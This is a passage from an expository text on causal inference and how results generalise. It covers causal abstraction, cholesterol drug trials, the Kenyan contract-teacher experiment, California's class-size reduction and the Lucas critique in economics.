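Many useful models leave out the parts of an aggregate. Engineers who use the temperature and pressure of a gas do not track its molecules, although many different arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. Rubenstein and colleagues give a test for when such a simplification is safe. It requires a detailed model, a rule for computing the simple model's variables from the detailed ones, and a list of permitted interventions, each of which must have a counterpart in the simple model.

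A researcher can then make a forecast either by carrying out the intervention in the detailed model and summarising the result, or by carrying out its counterpart in the simple model. If both methods give the same probabilities for every permitted intervention, Rubenstein and colleagues call the simple model an exact transformation of the detailed one. They also require sequences of interventions to carry over to the simple model. If somebody can remove one light bulb and then another in the detailed model, the simple model must allow the second step without undoing the first.

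A model with only total cholesterol and heart disease fails this test. Suppose one diet raises LDL by 10 points and another raises HDL by 10 points. In the simple model, both diets correspond to raising the total by 10, so its prediction is the same for both. In the worked example, the detailed model predicts that risk will rise by 20 after the first diet and fall by 10 after the second.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages pass the test in a linear model if every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes, even when the causes divide that effect differently among them. For example, suppose two taps fill two tanks of the same size. One tap sends 80% of its water to the left tank, and the other sends 30%. The level in each tank depends on which tap is open, but the average level depends only on the taps' average flow, because each litre from either tap adds one litre to the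 two tanks combined.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that this test is too easy to pass. If the only permitted "intervention" is to do nothing, two unrelated models can each count as a simplification of the other. Even with real interventions, a modeller can hide a difference between the models by choosing convenient counterparts for them or a convenient noise distribution. They propose stricter definitions, under which the models must agree for every noise distribution, and the rule that computes the simple variables must also determine the counterpart of each intervention.

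One of their examples is a campaign that can show either or both of two advertisements to 99 voters. The voters belong to three groups, and members of the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A simple model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals, because the campaign can only choose which advertisements to show. If somebody could bribe the third voter, the simple model would need a counterpart to the bribe, and it is not clear what that would be.

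*From Local to Cluster* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by keeping the parts separate instead of adding them up. Its graph has one node for a group of variables, but an intervention on the group must set every variable in it. For cholesterol, the intervention must specify one value for LDL and another for HDL. The graph is simpler than the full one, but the researcher can no longer ask what would happen if the total changed.

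### Confounding without a hidden cause

In the job-training example, motivation made the observed difference in earnings larger than the effect of the course. Researchers usually take such a gap between observation and experiment as a sign of confounding, where something affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2023) shows that aggregation can make an unconfounded relation look confounded, or a confounded one look unconfounded.

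In the first town above, nothing affects both cholesterol and heart disease, and one more point of total cholesterol goes with 1.4 more units of risk. A researcher tests a treatment that lowers LDL and HDL equally and finds an effect of only 0.5 per point. The difference of 0.9 arises because the treatment changes LDL and HDL in a different ratio from the one in which they vary between people, but the researcher would naturally attribute it to a hidden cause. A treatment that took 0.8 of each point from LDL and 0.2 from HDL would have an effect of 1.4, and the apparent confounding would disappear.

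Real confounding can also go unnoticed. Suppose smoking raises both LDL and the risk of heart disease, which increases the observed difference from 1.4 to 2 per point. A drug that lowers only LDL also has an effect of 2 per point. The observed difference matches the drug's effect, so the researcher wrongly concludes that nothing confounds the relationship between LDL and heart disease.

Zhu and colleagues think it is impractical to use only aggregates that avoid this problem. They suggest accepting that an aggregate's effect usually depends on what happens to its parts. A researcher can still give the effect a definite meaning by imagining an action that changes the parts as they already vary in the data. Zhu and colleagues call this action a natural macro intervention. In the first town, it is the treatment with the 0.8 and 0.2 split.

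This definition has a practical weakness. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a paper on instruments for aggregate treatments, points out that people often estimate an effect because they want to intervene in a way that does not appear in the data. A new drug is unlikely to split its effect between LDL and HDL as natural variation does. The paper also warns against imagined interventions that keep the parts' links to hidden causes, because a total could then appear to affect the outcome even if none of its parts did.

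How researchers group the parts can matter as much as how an action changes them. In a simulation by Huang, two variables had a correlation of 0.35 across 400 small areas. Grouping those areas into 20 connected districts could produce any correlation between −0.95 and +1.00, depending on where the boundaries ran.

### Drugs that raise HDL

The worked example assumes that raising HDL protects the heart. Many researchers used to believe this, and several companies developed drugs to raise HDL. Most of these drugs block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and similar particles. Blocking it raises HDL and usually lowers LDL. Niacin, a B vitamin, has both effects in large doses.

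Five large trials tested whether such drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes, mostly in people already taking statins, the standard drugs for lowering LDL. The trials were ILLUMINATE (torcetrapib, 2007), dal-OUTCOMES (dalcetrapib, 2012), HPS2-THRIVE (niacin, 2014), ACCELERATE (evacetrapib, 2017) and REVEAL (anacetrapib, 2017). The HPS2-THRIVE tablets also contained laropiprant, which reduces the flushing that niacin causes.

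| Trial | Participants | HDL | LDL | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 25% higher risk |
| dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | +31% to +40% | Little change | No clear change |
| HPS2-THRIVE | 25,673 | +14% | −16% | No clear change |
| ACCELERATE | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | No clear change |
| REVEAL | 30,449 | +104% | −18% (all cholesterol outside HDL) | 9% lower risk |

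If the formula in the worked example were right, all five drugs would have lowered the risk, and torcetrapib and evacetrapib would have lowered it a lot. But 93 people died in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the control group, and the manufacturer stopped the trial. Torcetrapib, like sibutramine, probably did harm through a side effect. It raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 points and also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt.

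Side effects alone don't explain all five results well. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by a third and changed LDL very little, so it came the closest of the five to testing HDL by itself. It had no measurable benefit for the heart. In AIM-HIGH (2011), a smaller niacin trial with 3,414 participants, doctors adjusted everybody's other drugs to keep LDL similar in the two groups. The niacin group had higher HDL, but 16.4% had a cardiovascular event, compared with 16.2% of the control group.

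Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied people with a gene variant that raises HDL but hardly affects other blood fats. The researchers expected these people to have 13% fewer heart attacks, based on the usual link between HDL and heart disease, but found no difference. High HDL may be more a sign of good health than a cause of it, since people who exercise and are not overweight tend to have higher HDL.

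So the −1 in the formula should probably be close to 0. Even then, the effect of lowering total cholesterol depends on how it is lowered. If risk is 2 × LDL, lowering the total by one point changes the risk by −2 if only LDL falls, by 0 if only HDL falls, and by −1 if both fall equally.

Some other way of raising HDL might still help. The blood test measures how much cholesterol HDL particles contain, not how fast they remove it from the arteries. A drug can fill the particles without speeding up removal, so "raise HDL" may itself be an ambiguous manipulation.

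### Drugs that lower LDL

Lowering LDL has a much better record. In 2010, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration combined 26 trials of statins with about 170,000 participants. For each millimole per litre (mmol/L) by which statins lowered LDL, the risk of a major cardiovascular event fell by 22%. One mmol/L is about 39 milligrams per decilitre, the unit used in the United States.

Statins block an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol. Among newer drugs, ezetimibe reduces how much cholesterol the gut absorbs, and PCSK9 inhibitors block a protein that destroys LDL receptors, which the liver uses to remove LDL from the blood. If the method of lowering LDL cholesterol matters little, all three should give about the same benefit for each mmol/L of reduction.

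Ezetimibe's effect is compatible with the 22% reduction in risk per mmol/L of LDL lowering for statins. In the IMPROVE-IT trial (2015), 18,144 people who had recently been in hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina were given either a statin or the same statin with ezetimibe. Adding ezetimibe lowered LDL by a further 0.41 mmol/L and the risk by 6.4%, which is about 15% per mmol/L, with a margin of error from 2% to 25%.

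Like statins, the PCSK9 inhibitor evolocumab reduced risk more after the first year. In the FOURIER trial (2017), which had 27,564 participants, it lowered LDL by about 1.45 mmol/L and the risk by 15%. That is only 11% per mmol/L, less than with statins, but half the participants were in the trial for less than 2.2 years, and statins too achieve only about half their usual benefit in the first year. The risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death was 16% lower in the first year and 25% lower after that, or 11% and then 18% per mmol/L.

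In a broader comparison in 2016, Michael Silverman and colleagues found that risk was 23% lower for each mmol/L fall in LDL in trials of statins, and 25% lower in trials of diets, ezetimibe, older drugs that bind bile acids, and an operation that bypasses part of the small intestine. The margins of error overlap almost completely. Diet, surgery and drugs appear to protect the heart about equally when they lower LDL by the same amount, even though they can have quite different effects on health for the same weight loss.

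A likely reason is that these treatments all lead the liver to take more LDL out of the blood, even though they start in different organs. The trials therefore show that where a treatment starts matters little when the last step is the same. They are weaker evidence about drugs that lower LDL in some other way.

Hormone therapy is an exception to the rule. In HERS (1998), a trial of oestrogen and progestin in 2,763 women with heart disease, the hormones lowered LDL by 11% and raised HDL by 10% compared with placebo. But the two groups had almost the same number of heart attacks and coronary deaths, and the hormone group had nearly three times as many blood clots in the veins. A harmful side effect of the hormones may have cancelled out the usual benefit of lower LDL.

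How long LDL stays low also matters. Brian Ference and colleagues (2012) studied nine variants in six genes, each of which lowers LDL slightly from birth. All nine gave similar estimates, and the combined estimate was a 54% lower risk of coronary heart disease per mmol/L reduction in LDL, more than twice the figure for statins. People with the variants had lower LDL for decades, compared with about five years for patients in the statin trials. A forecast therefore needs to include how long the reduction will last, even if it can leave out which gene or drug will produce it.

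Finally, the choice of treatment can matter for other outcomes even if it makes no difference to the heart. For example, statins slightly increase the risk of diabetes, and ezetimibe does not seem to. LDL is a good summary of how these treatments affect the arteries, but it doesn't capture their other effects.

### Obicetrapib and the next test

The figure for statins can also help explain the trials of HDL-raising drugs, because most of those drugs lowered LDL too. Anacetrapib lowered the cholesterol outside HDL by 0.44 mmol/L. A statin that did this would be expected to cut the risk by about 10%, and anacetrapib cut it by 9%, so doubling HDL seems to have had no further benefit. Niacin lowered LDL by 0.26 mmol/L, which would be expected to cut the risk by about 6%. The estimated reduction in HPS2-THRIVE, which tested niacin, was 4%, with a margin of error that includes 6%.

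Evacetrapib did not lower risk as much as its effect on LDL would predict. In the ACCELERATE trial, people taking it had LDL levels 0.75 mmol/L lower than the control group, which should have reduced their risk by about 17%, but the trial's margin of error rules out a reduction of more than 9%. Median follow-up was only 26 months, so some of the benefit may not have had time to appear.

Another explanation is that LDL cholesterol is a total that depends on how many particles there are and how much cholesterol each one holds. Ference and colleagues argued in 2017 that the danger comes mainly from the number of particles, which doctors can estimate by measuring a protein called apoB, since each particle carries one copy. In percentage terms, evacetrapib lowered apoB only about half as much as it lowered LDL cholesterol. It seems to have removed cholesterol from particles that stayed in the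 blood. If so, two drugs that lower LDL cholesterol equally can have different effects on the heart.

Obicetrapib, a newer CETP inhibitor, will be a test of these ideas. Its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma, now presents it as a drug for lowering LDL. The company's *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL rather than higher HDL.

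So far, the evidence on obicetrapib's effect on heart attacks and strokes comes from two trials that mainly measured blood fats. *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) combines their data on 2,884 people over one year. According to ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's Lipid Lowering Effect Improves Cardiovascular Event Risk*, LDL fell by 37.8% with obicetrapib and 4.6% with placebo, while HDL rose by 140% with obicetrapib and 1.5% with placebo. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) reports 23% fewer cardiovascular events with the drug and attributes 84.5% of this benefit to lower LDL and lipoprotein(a), a related particle.

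These figures are weak evidence. Only 123 people had a cardiovascular event, too few to rule out that the drug has no effect, and dividing an uncertain benefit into precise shares means little. Obicetrapib's similarity to evacetrapib is another reason for caution. Obicetrapib lowered LDL by about 0.78 mmol/L more than placebo, almost the same as evacetrapib's 0.75. It lowered apoB by 21.7%, again not much more than half the percentage fall in LDL.

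A much larger trial, PREVAIL, has enrolled over 9,500 people with cardiovascular disease but has no results yet. NewAmsterdam Pharma planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in the first quarter of 2027. If that result is not strong enough to stop the trial, it will probably continue until the end of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Sets PREVAIL Interim Analysis for Q4 2026*. If obicetrapib works as a statin would, the risk should fall by up to 18%. A much smaller benefit would suggest that how a drug lowers LDL matters after all, or that doctors should count particles instead of measuring cholesterol.

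The European Commission approved obicetrapib for treating high cholesterol in September 2026, before the final results of PREVAIL were available, on condition that the company supply them later, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026).

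## Extra teachers in Kenya: the same programme run by a charity and by the government

Two organisations can run the same programme by different means. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) gave schools an extra teacher and randomly assigned either a charity or the government to manage the scheme.

In 2009, the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for contract teachers, who work for a fixed term outside the civil service. Civil service teachers had secure jobs and earned an average of $261 a month. The contract teachers in the experiment had also completed teacher training, but they earned $67 or $121 a month, and schools could replace any they were dissatisfied with. The hope was that teachers who could lose their jobs would work harder. Earlier experiments in Kenya and India had found that contract teachers raised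 test scores.

### One contract, two organisations

The researchers chose 192 crowded government primary schools from all eight provinces and sorted them into groups of three with similar test scores and staffing. They then drew coloured balls from bags to decide which school in each group got a teacher through the Ministry of Education, which got one through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, and which got no extra teacher. The programme ran from June 2010 to October 2011. Both organisations offered the same contracts on the same dates, and one team of examiners tested pupils in English and maths before and after the programme.

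The table shows how far pupils' scores rose above those of the control group. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.18 would move an average pupil past about 7% of the others.

| Calculation | Charity | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for the school's earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
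| Change within each school | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

The gap between the organisations appears only after adjusting for pupils' scores before the programme, because the random draw happened to give the government schools with higher-scoring pupils. These pupils started 0.14 above the control group, compared with 0.04 for pupils in the charity's schools. The government's pupils finished 0.12 above the control group, so they already had their lead before the extra teachers arrived.

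Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the difference between the two programmes is less certain than the estimates of 0.18 and zero make it seem. The adjusted gap is 0.16, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.35. The researchers also tested different pupils before and after, so they could not follow individual children. The evidence that the charity's teachers helped is fairly good, and the evidence that the government's teachers helped less is moderate.

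Without this design, a researcher would have to compare separate studies, whose results may not be directly comparable. Bold and colleagues discuss an earlier Kenyan experiment that found a gain of 0.3 and an Indian one that found 0.15. The Kenyan figure covers only pupils in the contract teacher's own class, after 19 months, while the Indian figure covers every pupil in the school. A rough conversion to the gain per pupil taught per year gives 0.19 for Kenya and 0.3 for India, making the Indian gain the larger one. A gap of this size between two studies could come from differences in the tests, the pupils or how the gains were calculated. In the experiment with the ministry and World Vision, these were the same for both organisations.

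The design also avoids a weakness of the Kyoto electricity trial, where prices reduced electricity use far more than appeals did. The charity's schools had a contract teacher for an average of 13.0 of the 17 months, and the government's schools for 11.6. If the gain were proportional to this time, the government's schools would have gained about 0.16 instead of 0.02. Class size doesn't explain the gap either, because classes averaged about 61 pupils in both sets of schools.

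The draw shows whether the choice of organisation mattered, but not which of the many differences between a ministry and a charity was responsible.

### Late pay, fewer visits and a strike

To look for reasons, the researchers interviewed 111 contract teachers and visited schools unannounced.

| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that ever hired a contract teacher | 86% | 88% |
| Teachers who were friends or relatives of school staff or committee members | 37% | 67% |
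| Average delay in pay | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Teachers whose school received a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Teachers present during an unannounced visit | 73% | 63% |
| Teachers who felt that the union represented their interests | 15% | 38% |

Two-thirds of the government's teachers had personal connections at the school, but the pupils of these connected teachers improved no less than others. The government's teachers were also better educated on average, which made no clear difference to scores.

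Late pay is a more likely explanation. Each extra month of delay was associated with a gain about 0.06 smaller, so the government's longer delays could account for about a third of the gap. Monitoring visits and attendance could also explain part of it, but their links with test scores are too uncertain to tell.

The remaining explanation is political. In October 2010, four months into the experiment, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country without waiting for the results. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, sued the government and called a national strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and made all 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the experiment, but those working under the ministry may have expected it to, which would have given them less reason to fear the end of their temporary contracts.

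In the government's schools, pupils gained about 0.29 less where the teacher or school had contact with the union, and about 0.26 less where one of the 18,000 teachers also worked. The charity's schools showed neither pattern, although their teachers were about as likely to have contact with either. Bold and colleagues therefore attribute roughly half the gap to the political backlash.

That share is tentative, because teachers were not randomly assigned to meet the union. Another comparison in the paper suggests the union played a smaller role. Pupils whose teachers felt represented by the union gained about 0.2 less than others, as much as the whole gap between the organisations. But this feeling was only 23 percentage points more common among the government's teachers than the charity's, so it would account for about 0.05, or less than a third of the gap.

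### When every school hires at once

A large programme can have different results from a small one even when nobody opposes it. In the late 1980s, Tennessee's STAR experiment randomly assigned more than 11,500 pupils and their teachers, from kindergarten to third grade, to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or ordinary classes of 22 to 25 within their schools. In a 1999 analysis, the economist Alan Krueger found that small classes raised test scores by about four percentile points in the first year and by roughly one more in each later year. Chingos (2012), in *Class Size and Student Outcomes*, notes that state laws on class size became particularly popular after STAR.

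In 1996, California began paying schools to reduce classes from about 30 pupils to 20 in the same grades, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, report that this created 25,000 teaching posts in two years. Many of the people who filled them had never taught before or were not fully certified. Many experienced teachers also left schools in South Central Los Angeles for new posts in richer areas.

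California had no statewide tests before the programme, so Jepsen and Rivkin estimated the effects from differences in class size and staffing between grades and years within the same school. Ten fewer pupils per class raised a school's average score by 0.10 standard deviations in maths and 0.06 in reading, if the teachers stayed the same. A first-year teacher, compared with one who had at least two years' experience, lowered scores by 0.10 standard deviations in maths and 0.07 in reading.

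A pupil who moved from a class of 30 with an experienced teacher to a class of 20 with a new one therefore gained almost nothing. Most pupils gained more. If the share of first-year teachers in a school rose from 5% to 30% (invented figures), the average gain in maths would fall from 0.10 to 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.075. An earlier version of the study, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, reported that weaker teaching cancelled the whole benefit in some schools with mostly Black pupils. This is hard to explain by inexperience alone, because on the 2009 figures beginners would have had to replace nearly every experienced teacher in a school to cancel the benefit.

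Inexperienced teachers explain only part of the difference between the two states. STAR's gain of roughly 0.2 standard deviations is measured against the spread of individual pupils' scores, while California's figures are measured against the spread of school averages, which is narrower. In the Kenyan data, a gain of 0.18 on the pupils' scale equals 0.33 on the schools' scale. If the ratio were similar in California, its gain of 0.10 in maths would be about 0.06 on the pupils' scale, well below STAR's gain even with equally good teachers. The two states also used different tests, and California's reduced classes were still larger than STAR's small ones.

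STAR could not have revealed the harm from hiring so many teachers, because it needed few extra teachers and assigned them to small and ordinary classes at random. A single Californian school that reduced its class sizes alone would not have revealed it either, because it could choose from the usual applicants. When thousands of schools hire at once, each school's hiring affects whom the others can employ. Like vaccination, this breaks the requirement that one unit's treatment not affect another's outcome. A school in South Central Los Angeles could lose its best teachers because schools elsewhere reduced their class sizes.

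The speed of the change mattered as well as its size. Within a few years, the share of new teachers was almost back to its earlier level, so most of the harm came at the start. A slower programme might have reached the same class sizes with less harm. The exact rule can matter too. Jepsen and Rivkin cite a study by Sims, who found that schools met the limit of 20 partly by combining pupils from different grades in one class, and that this lowered achievement.

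A programme's results can change because of who runs it or, separately, because of how many places adopt it at once. In California, the same schools would have done the hiring in a smaller programme, but from better applicants. In Kenya, late pay could have harmed even a small government programme, whereas the strike was a response to the 18,000 new posts. The Kenyan experiment cannot fully separate these two causes, because the national programme was under way in both sets of schools. To separate them, researchers would need to repeat the comparison when the ministry was hiring few other contract teachers, or randomly assign some regions to a small programme and others to a large one.

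### Governments and charities in other programmes

Other evaluations suggest that the Kenyan result is part of a wider pattern. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) compared results from many development programmes and found smaller effects when governments ran them than when academics or charities did. The difference remained after accounting for the number of people in each study, so size alone does not seem to explain it. In a post for the World Bank, Vivalt calls this worrying if small charity projects are used to predict what a government would achieve on a larger scale.

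Such a comparison is broader than the Kenyan experiment but gives weaker evidence about how the way a programme is carried out affects its results. Governments may take on different kinds of programme, or work in places charities cannot reach, and either could make their results worse.

A charity's programme can also work better in some places than in others. Jeuland and Pattanayak (2024), in *NGOs and the Effectiveness of Interventions*, studied a charity's programme to get people to adopt a new technology. It was at least 30% more effective in villages where the charity had worked before, and this history mattered more than which variant of the programme a village received. The advantage was largest in the first few months, which suggests that people were readier to try something new if they already trusted the organisation. The villages where the charity had chosen to work earlier may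 also have differed in other ways. If trust is the reason, a lack of it could weaken a programme run by a charity that is new to a district, just as it could weaken one run by a ministry.

### Different treatments under one name

One could reply that the two sets of Kenyan schools received different treatments under the same name, "contract teacher", so it is unsurprising that the effects differed. Some schools got a teacher who expected to leave when the contract ended, while others got one who waited longer for each month's pay and perhaps hoped for a permanent job.

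The reply is correct. It is consistent with VanderWeele and Hernán's result on mixed versions, and it does not change the definition of do(X = x). The California case can be described the same way, with "a class of 20 with an experienced teacher" and "a class of 20 with a beginner" as separate treatments.

But someone forecasting a programme's effect has to describe the programme correctly before the results are in. In 2010, the two sets of contracts were identical on paper, but the programmes could have differed in the teachers' education, their connections at the school, the date their pay arrived, the number of inspections and their view of the union. Hiring friends and relatives had no visible link with test scores, though it might have seemed the most worrying difference. After an experiment, researchers can always explain the result by finding some detail that differed between the two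 groups and calling it part of the treatment, but that doesn't help anyone predict the next result.

Including every detail in the definition would leave too little data on each version. Bold and colleagues chose some details in advance and, besides which organisation ran the programme, randomly varied the teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school's management committee was trained to supervise them. This made 16 versions, with only 4 or 12 schools each. The best government version combined higher pay, central hiring and a trained committee, and raised scores by 0.53, but that figure comes from four schools at most. In earlier drafts of the paper, a simpler calculation found no effect from any of the three variations.

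The ministry's national programme left out the committee training. The most similar version in the experiment had an estimated effect of −0.25, though the margin of error easily includes zero. A programme labelled "a government contract teacher" could therefore succeed or fail, depending on details missing from the label. Construct validity is the match between a label and what researchers actually tested. *The Necessity of Construct and External Validity for Generalized Causal Claims* treats it as essential for applying a result elsewhere.

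Some details are also beyond the organiser's control. A ministry can promise to pay on time, but it cannot make the union accept its plan. California could not have put an experienced teacher in every new classroom in 1996, because there were not enough of them. The estimate for smaller classes with equally good teachers was correct, but the state could not create such classes that quickly.

In 2023, Noam Angrist and Rachael Meager reviewed randomised trials of targeted instruction, which groups children by what they can already do instead of by age. The reported effects differed by a factor of about ten. Most of this variation was explained by whether teachers or volunteers gave the lessons and how fully they carried out the programme. Angrist and Meager identified these two details from trials that had already finished, so using them to forecast the result of a new trial would be a stricter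 test.

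## Tax cuts and interest rates: when people respond to the policy behind the number

Some of the government's contract teachers in Kenya may have worked less hard because they expected permanent jobs, although nothing in their contracts had changed. Economists face this problem whenever people act on what they think a policy will do later. They call it the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that equations fitted to data from one policy cannot show what would happen under another, because people who understand the new policy will respond differently.

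### An extra 100 this year

Suppose a household wants to spend the same amount every year and can save or borrow at 5% interest. To keep the sums simple, assume it plans as if it will live for ever. The government gives it an extra 100 this year.

If the household expects no further payments, it can raise its spending by 4.76 a year. It spends 4.76 now and saves the other 95.24, which earns 4.76 in interest every year from then on. If it expects another 100 every year, it can spend the whole 100 each time. In general, if x₀ is the extra income this year and x₁, x₂ and so on are the extra amounts it expects in later years:

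Rise in yearly spending = (0.05/1.05) · (x₀ + x₁/1.05 + x₂/1.05² + …)

A payment that lasts three years, for example, raises spending by 13.6. This year's income is the same in all three cases.

Suppose an economist has data from a period when half of all changes in income were permanent and half lasted one year, and households could not tell which was which. A household that received an extra 100 raised its spending by 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 4.76 = 52.4. The economist finds this relationship in the data and uses it to forecast the effects of two policies that the government announces in advance.

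| Announced policy | Forecast rise in spending this year | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 this year only | 52.4 | 4.8 |
| 100 every year | 52.4 | 100 |

The data were accurate and unconfounded. The forecasts fail because do(income = x) changes only the equation for income, while each announcement also changes the equation for spending, so modularity fails for the spending equation. In the old data, households spent 52% of any extra income, but they spend 5% of an announced one-off payment and all of an announced permanent one.

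Adding expected future income to the graph would fix the model. The announcement would then have one arrow to this year's income and another to expected income, and the formula above would hold for both policies. The announcement's effect on expectations would be an ordinary side effect. But most data sets don't include what people expect, and the government can't set expectations directly, since people may not believe what it announces.

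### Tax credits and inflation

A temporary payment has less effect on household spending than a permanent one, but Lucas showed that the opposite can be true of tax credits for business investment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how these credits affect purchases of machinery, assuming that firms expected each credit to be permanent. In a recession, governments often make such credits temporary so that firms will buy machines now instead of later.

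In an example using Lucas's rates, a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the interest rate is 14%. A firm that buys the machine and sells it a year later pays 114 including interest and gets 85 back, so the machine costs it 29 for the year. A permanent 10% credit lowers both the purchase price and the resale value by a tenth, because the next buyer can claim the credit too. The yearly cost falls to 26.1, a saving of 2.9.

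If credits instead last one year and then disappear for five years on average, the firm pays 90 plus interest while the credit is available and can sell the used machine at its full value of 85, so the yearly cost is 17.6. In years without a credit, the cost is 30.7, slightly above 29, because there is a one-in-five chance that a new credit will lower the resale value. Introducing the credit lowers the cost by 13.1, about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. If firms expect the credit to come and go every year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas thought the true ratio would be somewhat lower, since firms need more than a year to adjust, but still large enough to make the published estimates far too small.

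His other example was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose sellers expect inflation of 2%. When a seller's own price rises by more than that, the seller cannot tell at once whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising, and so produces a little more. If each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, output will be 0.5% above normal in years with 3% inflation. If a government then raised inflation to 5% permanently, expecting to keep output 1.5% above normal, output would return to normal once sellers came to expect 5%.

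Lucas concluded from these examples that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". A model could be excellent at forecasting next year's economy under the existing policy but useless for choosing between policies. Behaviour can also change quickly. When the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people pay part of it out of savings, so they immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income.

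Lucas added that the change in behaviour "depends crucially on the way the policy change is carried out". If a government announces a rule and people understand it, economists may be able to predict their response from behaviour under earlier rules. If the government makes a series of unexplained decisions, people will work out the new policy only gradually, and nobody can predict how. He advised governments that want predictable results to explain their policies to citizens.

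### Which changes leave an equation intact

Economists had seen the general problem decades earlier, and Lucas credited one of them, Jacob Marschak. In 1944, the economist Trygve Haavelmo compared economic relations to the link between a car's throttle and its speed. A driver could measure this link precisely on a flat, dry road and use it to choose a speed. But the measured link would fail as soon as part of the engine changed, and it would not help anyone understand how the car worked. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it holds when other parts of the system change.

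Marschak's 1953 example was a firm that sells a taxed product. If the tax has never changed and never will, the firm can use its past records of output and profit to decide how much to produce. If the tax is about to change, the firm needs separate estimates of demand, costs and the tax, because the old link between output and profit depended on the old rate. Vansteenberghe (2026) describes the practical side of this idea, Marschak's maxim, in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*. A researcher needs to estimate only the combination of quantities that a particular decision requires, which is often much easier than estimating every part of an economy.

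In 1962, Leonid Hurwicz stated the principle in general terms. An equation is structural relative to a class of changes if it stays the same under all of them, so calling it structural is meaningless without specifying the changes. The economist's estimate that households spend 52% of extra income is structural for unexplained payments that continue half the time, but not for announced one-off payments. The formula with expected income covers announced payments of any length, but it would fail if banks stopped lending, because households might then be unable to borrow against next year's payment.

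Modularity is therefore a claim about particular actions. A causal graph alone cannot show whether an equation will still hold after a tax rebate, even if the equation has fitted the data for decades.

### Do people look ahead?

Households spend more of temporary tax rebates than the simple theory predicts. In 2008, the US government sent most households a one-off payment. The date depended on the last two digits of the recipient's Social Security number, which are effectively random. Jonathan Parker and colleagues compared households that had received the money with those still waiting. Within three months, households had spent 12% to 30% of the payment on everyday goods and services, or 50% to 90% if purchases such as cars are included. The theory predicts about 5% in a whole year. Later researchers corrected a problem with the method, which roughly halved the estimates but left them well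 above 5%.

One reason is that many people have little savings and cannot easily borrow. A household that would like to spend more than it has will spend an extra 100 at once, whether or not it expects more next year, so the length of the policy doesn't affect its spending this year. If such households receive 30% of a one-off payment and the rest behave as Lucas assumed, total spending rises by 30 + 0.7 × 4.76 = 33.3 per 100. A permanent payment still raises it by 100, so the gap between the two policies is smaller than in the simple theory.

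A large experiment in Kenya tested the effect of expectations more directly. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, researchers worked with the charity GiveDirectly in 295 villages. Adults in 44 randomly chosen villages were promised about $0.75 a day for 12 years, and those in 80 others were promised payments for only two years. Another 100 villages received nothing. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income* that the short-term payments had noticeably smaller economic effects than the long-term ones, although both groups had received the same amount so far and differed in how much more they could expect.

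People in the remaining villages received a single large sum, and the economic effects were at least as big as those of the 12-year payments. This suggests that expectations mattered partly because of what people wanted to buy. Starting a business can require a lot of money at once, which people can get from one large payment or by saving small ones. Saving may be easier when people know the payments will continue.

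Tests on whole economies have given mixed results. Vansteenberghe reviews several that checked whether estimated equations shifted after monetary policy changed. Jesper Lindé concluded in 2001 that a standard test could not detect such shifts with the small samples available. Glenn Rudebusch found in 2005 that the Lucas critique mattered only modestly for models of monetary policy, and thought it unlikely that the tests had missed large shifts. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2003 that some models in which people look ahead were less stable than models that relied on past behaviour. That is evidence against those models, but people may still look ahead in ways that the models describe badly.

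Policy can also shift an equation when nobody's behaviour has changed. Suppose the central bank raises interest rates whenever low unemployment is likely to push up inflation. The better it does this, the less inflation varies with unemployment in the data, and the flatter the Phillips curve, which relates the two, appears. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that this is why the measured curve flattened. An economist who took the flat curve to mean that low unemployment no longer causes inflation might advise the bank to stop raising rates, and inflation would then return.

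The critique may matter little for small policy changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that the public would take a long time to notice a modest departure from normal policy. Until then, forecasts from past data could remain accurate. But the argument does not apply to a policy that works because people notice it, such as a central bank's promise to keep rates low for years.

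### When only the expected path matters

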